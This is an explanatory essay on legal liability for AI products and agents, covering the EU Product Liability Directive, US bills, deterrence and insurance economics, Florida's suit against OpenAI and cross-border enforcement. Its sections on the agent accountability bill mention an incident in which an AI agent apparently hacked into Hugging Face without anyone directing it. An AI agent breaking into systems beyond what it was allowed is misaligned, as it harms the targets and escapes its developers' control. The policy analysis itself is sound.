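Britain is considering a change that would bring its law closer to the EU's. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, proposed treating software and AI systems as products under Britain's strict liability law. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to report late in 2027, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). The government would then decide whether to legislate. In the meantime, British companies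 that sell software to people in the EU will have to deal with the Directive.

US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products nationwide and let individuals, states and the federal government sue developers over defective designs or inadequate warnings. A deployer could be liable as a developer if it substantially changed a system or intentionally misused it. Congress has not passed the bill, so whether a chatbot is a product still depends largely on the state and the judge.

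### Would these rules chill innovation?

Companies object that nobody can predict everything a general-purpose model will do, so strict liability would make them pay for mistakes they could not have prevented. One lawsuit could put a start-up out of business, though a large developer can afford a few. Companies might also avoid medicine and education, where their products could do the most good, or delay useful updates for fear of creating a new defect.

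There is some evidence for this from lawsuits against suppliers of materials for American medical implants around 1990. After a jaw implant failed and its manufacturer went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the raw material. Large suppliers then became reluctant to sell to implant makers, and Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found a large fall in new implant patents compared with other medical technology. The developer of the model behind the insulin app might similarly ban medical uses instead of testing for them.

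Van Sparrentak replied to the general argument by saying, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." This is a fair answer to anyone who wants an exemption for AI, but it doesn't address the problem of suppliers. A phone charger's maker knows what the charger is for, while a model's developer may have thousands of customers it knows little about.

The Directive partly solves that problem. Component makers aren't liable when the product's design caused the defect. Under Article 12, a manufacturer can also agree not to reclaim compensation from a small software supplier whose component it buys. In both cases the supplier gets some protection, and the patient can still claim from the manufacturer for her broken hip. The Directive also provides a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered, but the manufacturer can use it too. The patient would then recover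 nothing under the Directive unless her country had removed that defence.

If the law removed liability altogether, the patient, her family or the public health service would pay for the harm, although none of them had any say in whether the developer tested its update. The developer would also have less reason to run the test. A better way to protect useful but risky products is to limit suppliers' liability openly, as the US Congress did for implant materials in 1998, and to keep someone else responsible for compensating the victims.

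## Making the consequences reach those who decide

A court can make a company pay for a broken hip, but this changes how other companies behave only if their managers expect the same treatment. Suppose a developer can gain €20 million by skipping some tests and releasing a model early. Its managers think there is a 25% chance that anyone will hold the company to account for the harm this may cause. The prospect of a penalty deters them only if:

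chance of being held to account × penalty > gain from the shortcut

The penalty therefore has to exceed €80 million. If a court took back only the €20 million, the company would still come out €15 million ahead on average. The 25% chance matches the lower estimates of how much corporate fraud is detected, so it isn't especially pessimistic.

Delay weakens the penalty further. If the company pays seven years later and can earn 10% a year on the money until then, €80 million costs it only about €41 million in today's terms. The penalty would have to be about €156 million to have the same effect as €80 million paid immediately. A seven-year wait is realistic, as *Benavides v. Tesla* shows.

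Now suppose the company owns only €30 million. A court can order it to pay €80 million but can't collect more than it has. Its expected loss is 25% of €30 million, or €7.5 million, so the shortcut is still profitable, and a larger penalty wouldn't change that. The chance of being held to account would have to rise above two-thirds to make the shortcut unprofitable, which is one reason logs and audits matter so much for small companies.

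### Companies that cannot pay

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analyses what happens when a company is judgment-proof, meaning that it owns too little to pay for the harm it may cause. The company takes too little care because it ignores any harm beyond what it could pay for. It also takes on too many risky projects and has little reason to buy insurance, which would mostly protect other people.

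The problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose a precaution costs €5 million and lowers the chance of a €100 million accident from 20% to 5%. It prevents €15 million of expected harm, so the company should take it. But the company owns only €30 million:

| | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the precaution | 20% × €30m = €6m | 20% × €30m = €6m |
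| Expected loss with the precaution | 5% × €30m = €1.5m | Nothing, because it took due care |
| What the precaution saves the company | €4.5m | €6m |
| Does it spend the €5m? | No | Yes |

This counts in favour of Bryson and Theodorou's due-diligence test, which also frees a careful maker from liability. It depends on a court being able to tell whether the company took the precaution.

Neither rule works well for a catastrophe. If the same company releases an agent with a 1% chance of causing €10 billion of harm, the expected harm is €100 million. The company's expected loss is only €300,000, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Even the largest developer could not pay for the damage from a pandemic or a long failure of a country's power grid. Much of a developer's value also consists of expected future profits, which could vanish on the day of the disaster,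 when victims would need the money.

Companies can also make themselves judgment-proof on purpose by putting a dangerous activity into a small subsidiary. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in 1990 that attempts to avoid liability had increased the number of small American companies by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. The figure is uncertain because they inferred the motive from the industries in which small companies had multiplied, but it supports Bryson's worry about shell companies.

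### Four ways to cover harm that a company cannot pay for

| Remedy | When the developer feels the cost | Who has to judge the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | Every year, as a premium | The insurer |
| Punitive damages for near misses | After a small accident | A judge or jury |
| Approval before release | Before the product earns anything | A regulator |
| A state-backed scheme | Partly every year and partly after an accident, including a rival's | Insurers, other developers and the legislature |

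Insurance makes a poor company behave more like a rich one if the premium depends on the company's conduct. Suppose a company is worth €30 million, and testing would lower the yearly chance of a €100 million accident from 5% to 2%. Without insurance, the company can lose only the €30 million it is worth, so the tests would reduce its expected loss by only €900,000 a year. An insurer that covered the whole loss could charge about €5 million a year without the tests and €2 million with them, plus its own costs, so the tests would save the company €3 million a year.

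If the insurer can't observe whether a company tests its products, every company pays the same premium and the incentive to test disappears. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found that when American states made car insurance compulsory, fewer drivers went uninsured but more people died on the roads. Insurers also have little history for pricing AI risks. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. If a law required AI companies to buy cover that nobody would sell, it would effectively ban their products.

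Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a second remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Nobody can collect damages after a large enough catastrophe, so he would have courts award punitive damages for that risk earlier, when a similar failure causes a small accident. For example, a model might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing €1 trillion of harm, which is an expected loss of €100 million. The same weakness might have a 10% chance of causing a €1 million accident. If courts added €1 billion in punitive damages for that accident, the developer would face an expected cost of €100 million before releasing the model.

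The idea is ingenious, but a jury would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The award here is a thousand times the compensation, so a legislature would probably have to create a different kind of penalty. A small developer couldn't pay €1 billion, which is why Weil also recommends compulsory insurance. Someone also has to bring the claim, and Hugging Face has not sued over its break-in, which looks like the kind of near miss Weil has in mind.

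Approval before release doesn't depend on how much the company owns. Violations are also easy to detect, because anyone can see that a company has released a product without permission. If the chance of being caught is close to 100%, a penalty slightly above €20 million is enough to deter the shortcut, and the company with €30 million can pay it. But the regulator has to know what to look for, and people lose out when useful products are delayed. Approval at release would also have come too late for Hugging Face, since OpenAI was still testing its agents. A regulator would have to approve the most dangerous tests too.

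The American nuclear industry has combined insurance with government backing since 1957. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each operator buys about $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of every reactor in the country contribute up to a fixed amount per reactor, which brings the total available to roughly $16 billion. The operators' liability stops there, and Congress decides whether to pay for the rest. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

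The shared layer gives each operator a reason to care whether the others are careful. After Three Mile Island, the industry set up an institute to inspect its own plants. The sociologist Joseph Rees described it in *Hostages of Each Other*. But the cap leaves the public carrying the risk of the worst accidents without charging for it, which critics call a subsidy. The scheme also works alongside strict licensing, so it is weak evidence for what a pool could achieve by itself.

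The handful of companies that train the most capable models could form a similar pool, but they might need an exemption from competition law to inspect each other. Senator Josh Hawley rejects such exemptions because he doesn't want AI companies to collude or write their own rules, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Instead, a public inspector could visit the companies, and the pool could base its charges on the inspector's findings.

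### Does liability change what people do?

Hawley predicted at a Senate hearing in September that companies would give "a little bit more attention" to how they develop and train their models if they were liable for the results. Evidence from other industries suggests that liability does change behaviour, though not always in the way legislators intended.

In a 2012 paper, Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok studied how product liability affects small aircraft accidents. American manufacturers had blamed lawsuits for the collapse of their industry, which sold about 18,000 small aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. That year, Congress exempted manufacturers from most product liability claims over aircraft more than 18 years old. Aircraft passed this age at different times, so Helland and Tabarrok could compare accidents before and after the exemption applied to each one.

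The probability of an aircraft accident fell by about 13.6% when the manufacturer's liability ended. Owners flew somewhat less, made fewer flights at night and retired some old aircraft. Pilots were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. Helland and Tabarrok concluded that people took more care once they or their families could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer.

This is good evidence that users respond to liability, but weak evidence about how manufacturers respond, since they could hardly redesign an aircraft they had sold 18 years earlier. An AI developer, by contrast, can update its product overnight. The study is more relevant to a deployer that relies on a supplier to pay for its mistakes. The letting agency might watch its heating agent more closely if it had to pay part of the cost of each flood.

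Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod studied whether liability makes doctors more careful by comparing American births from 1989 to 2001 in states that changed their malpractice laws and states that did not. Complications became more common where states capped damages for pain and suffering, and less common where states stopped making one defendant pay for another's fault. Under the old rule, a careless doctor could leave most of the bill to a hospital with more money. Both results suggest that doctors took more care when they faced more of the consequences of their decisions. When an AI product harms someone, whoever compensates the victim should therefore be able to recover the money from whoever was careless.

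Liability can also discourage useful products, as the lawsuits against suppliers of implant materials did. In Galasso and Luo's study, patents for implants fell by about a third relative to patents for other medical devices. The suppliers' patents for plastics did not fall significantly, probably because implants were a tiny part of their business. So the loss fell on patients who might have benefited from new implants, rather than on the suppliers. But patents are only a rough measure of useful inventions, and the suppliers faced claims vastly larger than their earnings from implants.

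Shavell himself raises the broadest doubts. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell argue that the law does little good for many widely sold products, because companies that sell dangerous goods already suffer from bad publicity, regulators set safety standards, and many victims have insurance. They also estimate that lawyers and administration cost about a dollar for every dollar that reaches a victim, which makes liability a very expensive way to compensate victims if it barely improves safety.

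John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied in the same journal that Polinsky and Shavell had too little evidence to claim that liability barely affects safety. Customers often can't judge a product's dangers, and regulators miss some of them or act late. They also argued that the law exists partly so that people can demand an answer from whoever injured them, which an insurance payment doesn't provide. Polinsky and Shavell answered that supporters of such a costly system should have to show that it works.

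The reply is stronger for AI products than for toasters. Polinsky and Shavell's argument relies on customers who can buy from someone else, but the neighbour below the flooded flat never chose the heating agent. Regulators also have much less experience with AI than with household goods. Their point about legal costs still applies, and it favours sending small claims to cheap tribunals like the one Jake Moffatt used against Air Canada.

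### Fines and recalls

Public authorities can punish a company without waiting for a victim to sue. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| | Turnover of €100 million | Turnover of €20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 3% of turnover | €3 million | €600 million |
| Highest possible fine | €15 million | €600 million |
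| As a share of turnover | 15% | 3% |
| Largest gain that this fine could deter at a 25% chance | €3.75 million | €150 million |

The last row assumes that the Commission always imposes the highest fine, which is unlikely. Even then, the fine alone would not deter either company from a large enough shortcut. The smaller one would gain from saving €20 million, and the larger one from being first to market with a product worth €1 billion. Fines also come out of shareholders' money, while the manager who ordered an early launch may already have collected a bonus for it.

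A recall can cost a company more than a fine because it stops sales. The European Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The developer can do this in minutes if the model runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall the copies of an openly released model.

A recall may also be too mild. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because Autopilot's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. Tesla sent out a software update, so nobody had to return a car. Four months later the federal safety regulator began investigating whether the update worked, partly because cars that had received it were still crashing. Whoever orders a software recall should therefore also test the corrected version.

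The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made companies destroy software. It required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete the facial recognition models it had built from users' photos without proper consent. Deletion takes away what a company gained by breaking the rules, so nobody has to calculate how much that was. Deleting a model that cost billions to train would be a drastic penalty, and a court would probably want strong proof that the wrongdoing had shaped the model.

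### Florida's case against OpenAI and Sam Altman

A court can issue an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, instead of punishing a company for what it has done. Florida is asking for one against OpenAI. It is also trying to hold the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

The case arose from a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 that killed two people. The suspect had allegedly used ChatGPT beforehand. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026, according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*, and sued in June. Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026) describes the suit as a ten-count consumer-protection case. Florida accuses OpenAI of knowingly marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while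 hiding serious risks. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was responsible for the shooting and calls it a general-purpose tool that hundreds of millions of people use lawfully.

The first argument was over which court should hear the case. A federal judge sent it back to Florida's own courts in September, as Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, reports. On 28 September, Uthmeier asked a state court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), the order would stop OpenAI from:

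- developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval
- offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida
- collecting data from children under 13 without written notice
- misrepresenting how safe and accurate ChatGPT is
- claiming human attributes for it that it lacks
- letting it prolong conversations to keep people using it

Uthmeier used Altman's calls for a slowdown against him, writing that OpenAI's executives "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". OpenAI replied that it had already paused training its most capable models and would resume only when confident in additional safeguards.

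The requests about children and advertising resemble orders that courts often make in consumer cases. The first request is much more ambitious because it would affect work outside Florida and require the court to decide who counts as independent and what they should approve. A judge in a rural county has no staff for this. The advantage of an injunction is that the judge doesn't need to put a price on a catastrophe, and a company that disobeys is in contempt of court, however rich it is.

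To hold Altman liable, Florida has to connect him to the deception, and his being chief executive isn't enough. American courts generally require an executive to have taken part in a company's deceptive practice, or to have known about it and had the power to stop it. Internal warnings would matter because they could show what he knew and when.

Neither Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* in late October nor Dickinson Wright on 9 November reported a ruling on the injunction. The firm's lawyers expect other states to draft similar cases. Naming Altman may affect other executives even if Florida loses, because defending against a personal claim is unpleasant and takes time.

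### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy's bill of October 2026 would change what prosecutors have to prove when nobody intended an agent's break-in.

According to MeriTalk, a developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack but did not put reasonable safeguards in place. An operator, which includes most deployers, would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Software can't be reckless in the legal sense, so a court would presumably ask whether the operator was. Hawley puts this more clearly, saying users would be liable if they deployed agents "in a reckless way". Federal and state attorneys general could also ask courts to stop an operator or developer that committed or attempted a hacking offence.

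Because of the words "had reason to know", a developer that never tested its agent for hacking could not plead ignorance if a competent developer would have tested. But this comes close to making carelessness a crime, which legislators normally do only for serious dangers. When Hawley described his plan, he spoke of charging companies that *know* what their agents can do. A sensible compromise would require actual knowledge for prison but only "reason to know" for damages.

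If the law had been in force in July, a prosecutor would have had little trouble proving knowledge in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI was measuring its agents' hacking ability. The argument would have been about whether OpenAI's safeguards were reasonable. Congress can't now apply the criminal part of the law to what happened in July, because the American constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

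Murphy says the bill would make the heads of big AI companies "develop responsibly or face prison time". That may promise too much, because a chief executive of a large company can often say that someone else approved the test, and a prosecutor would have to prove what the executive personally knew or did. American food law doesn't always require such proof. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse because he had the authority to fix the problem and had not. He was fined $250. A rule like this applies even to top executives, but it would be unjust to imprison someone under it without proof of knowledge.

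RedState, a conservative news site, compares the bill to making car manufacturers liable when robbers use their cars to get away. The comparison works when a criminal tells an agent to attack a bank, but not for the Hugging Face incident, where the agent acted without a criminal directing it. RedState also argues that heavy liability would hold back American companies in a race with China. The evidence on implants gives this some support, but a bill that requires only reasonable safeguards should deter useful work less than strict liability would.

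Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers anyway, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes another bill, from Representative Lori Trahan, that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, which could help people in the neighbour's position.

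On 9 November, Dickinson Wright still described the Hawley and Murphy bill as a proposal. If Congress doesn't pass it before the new session begins in January, it lapses and the senators would have to introduce it again. The new Congress may be more receptive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Those majorities are short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation.

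Liability rules may be easier to pass than others. Trump's Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told lawmakers in September that the best guarantee of safety was to make AI's creators "liable for what they build and generate", according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*.

### Scapegoats and secrets

There is a serious case against personal liability. A large organisation under pressure can usually find a junior employee to blame for making the last mistake. Uber's operator was convicted over the crash in Tempe, while no Uber executive was charged. Bryson and Theodorou warn against shifting blame this way and say that successful regulation has to look at the whole context in which an individual acted. People who fear prosecution may also stop writing things down and hide mistakes that others could learn from.

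Danish air traffic control provides some evidence that the threat of punishment encourages secrecy. Controllers used to risk punishment if they reported that they had let two aircraft fly too close together. In 2001 Denmark passed a law that protected people who reported such incidents promptly. Reports rose from about 15 in the year before the new system to 980 in its first year. The near misses had presumably been happening all along, though the increase in reports doesn't prove that flying became safer.

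British regulators can hold a bank's senior managers accountable for a failure, not just the last person to touch the system. Each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities, and regulators can penalise one who failed to take reasonable steps in that area. In 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and up to 1.9 million people lost access to online banking. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, its former chief information officer, £81,620 for not making sure that the supplier was ready.

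Abarca had real authority over the supplier, so he was not a crumple zone. Still, he was the only individual fined for a failure that involved many people, including executives who outranked him. Naming the responsible manager in advance makes it harder to pick a scapegoat afterwards, but a regulator can still penalize one named manager and pursue no one else.

An AI law could apply the same idea to the person who can delay a launch or stop a test. It should protect employees who report a problem promptly, as the Danish law does, and reserve its harshest penalties for people who conceal one. An engineer who reported on 27 June that agents were misbehaving would then be protected, and a manager who ignored the report would have to explain why.

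### A promise without a penalty

The White House took a different approach on 29 September 2026, when Trump and the heads of several AI companies announced safety commitments that include layers of internal controls and outside audits. The document, as quoted by Roll Call, says every company is responsible for developing its technology safely. Trump called it "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that the companies could simply choose to stop being morally bound, Krishnan reports.

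By Bovens's definition, this is at best half of accountability. The companies have promised to explain themselves to auditors, but the accord has no penalty for a company that dismisses its auditor or ignores the findings. With a legal penalty of zero, the deterrence formula gives no legal deterrent, however likely detection is. A company that broke its promise could still lose customers, staff or the president's goodwill, but those losses depend on the president's mood and on how much the public hears.

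A voluntary promise can acquire legal force. Ohm told senators that the FTC's ban on unfair and deceptive practices could be a basis for holding AI companies accountable. If a company advertised that it followed the accord but ignored it, the FTC could argue that the company had misled its customers. This gives companies a reason to keep the promises they advertise, but also to promise less.

### When the builder is in another country

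Bryson and Theodorou call the international reach of digital companies the second special problem of AI, though they note that it affects all information technology. A developer can earn money in a country where it has no office, staff or bank account. The usual response is to require that someone in that country be answerable.

The AI Act generally requires a developer outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before selling a general-purpose model there. The representative keeps the technical documents and deals with the AI Office. Importers have their own duties for high-risk systems, and the Product Liability Directive lets an injured person sue an importer or representative. But a representative can be judgment-proof too, since it may be a small office with few assets. European data protection law provides for a similar representative, and an English court held in 2021 that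 the representative was not liable for what the foreign company had done.

Fines may not deter a developer that has nothing to lose in Europe. Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photos of faces from the internet and sold a search service to police forces. In 2022 the French, Greek and Italian data protection authorities each fined it €20 million. France added €5.2 million the next year because Clearview had not obeyed the first order. The Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview said that it had no customers or place of business in the EU and that European law did not apply to it. The Dutch authority then announced that it was investigating whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable, since they might travel to Europe even if the company kept no money there.

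A country can arrest executives of foreign companies when they travel there, but it may not be able to reach those who stay home. Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions only during tests. American agents arrested Oliver Schmidt, one of its managers, at Miami airport in 2017 on his way home from a holiday, and a judge sentenced him to seven years in prison. Prosecutors also charged Martin Winterkorn, the former chief executive, but he stayed in Germany, which does not extradite its citizens to the United States.

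Market access gives a government more leverage than a fine it can't collect. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI restored the service four weeks later after adding privacy information and an age check. The threat of a block works if the market is worth more to the company than the change would cost. If the change costs €10 million, a developer that earns €2 million a year in a small country may leave, but one that earns €500 million across the EU will probably make the change. Small countries therefore have good reason to act together.

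National regulation works less well against a developer that doesn't need the local market. When Italy questioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025, the companies behind it replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. Italy ordered them to stop processing Italians' data. But DeepSeek had also published its models' weights, and people who had downloaded the weights could keep using them.

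Evidence is also harder to get when it is held abroad. The Australian government had to rely on OpenAI to learn that someone had entered its Medicare portal. A court can ask a foreign court for documents under the 1970 Hague Evidence Convention, but this is slow, and many countries refuse broad requests made before a trial. American law is unusually helpful to foreigners. Federal courts may order a company in their district to hand over evidence for a foreign case, so a patient in Spain could ask a court in California for a developer's logs. But judges can refuse, and the patient would need an American lawyer. It is often easier for her own court to count the missing logs against the company, as the Product Liability Directive and Italy's Decree 160/2026 allow.

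Collecting damages or a fine from a company abroad may require a treaty. Under the 2019 Hague Judgments Convention, member countries enforce many of each other's civil judgments. The United States has signed but not ratified it. Most American states have laws for recognising foreign money judgments, but these exclude fines and penalties. A Spanish patient may therefore be able to collect compensation in California when a Spanish regulator cannot collect a fine. German courts, in turn, have refused to enforce American punitive damages.

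The nuclear treaties of the 1960s are a better model for large accidents. They make the plant's operator liable wherever the victims live, require it to hold insurance, and generally send the case to the courts of the country where the accident happened. The other member countries then have to enforce the judgment. An AI treaty would need a different rule for choosing the court, because an agent can run in one country, take its instructions from a second and do damage in twenty others. The courts of the country where the victim was harmed would be a reasonable choice. Persuading the developers' home countries to agree would be much harder, since they would be exposing their own companies to foreign judges.

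A country can do a lot without waiting for a treaty. It can hold the local deployer liable, as with the letting agency, so the deployer has to find a supplier who will share the cost. It can order app stores and payment companies to stop dealing with a developer that ignores its courts. It can also require foreign developers to buy insurance that pays out locally as a condition of selling there. If a developer refused to appear in court after an accident, the victim could claim from the insurer, which would have the money and the motive to pursue the developer in its home country.
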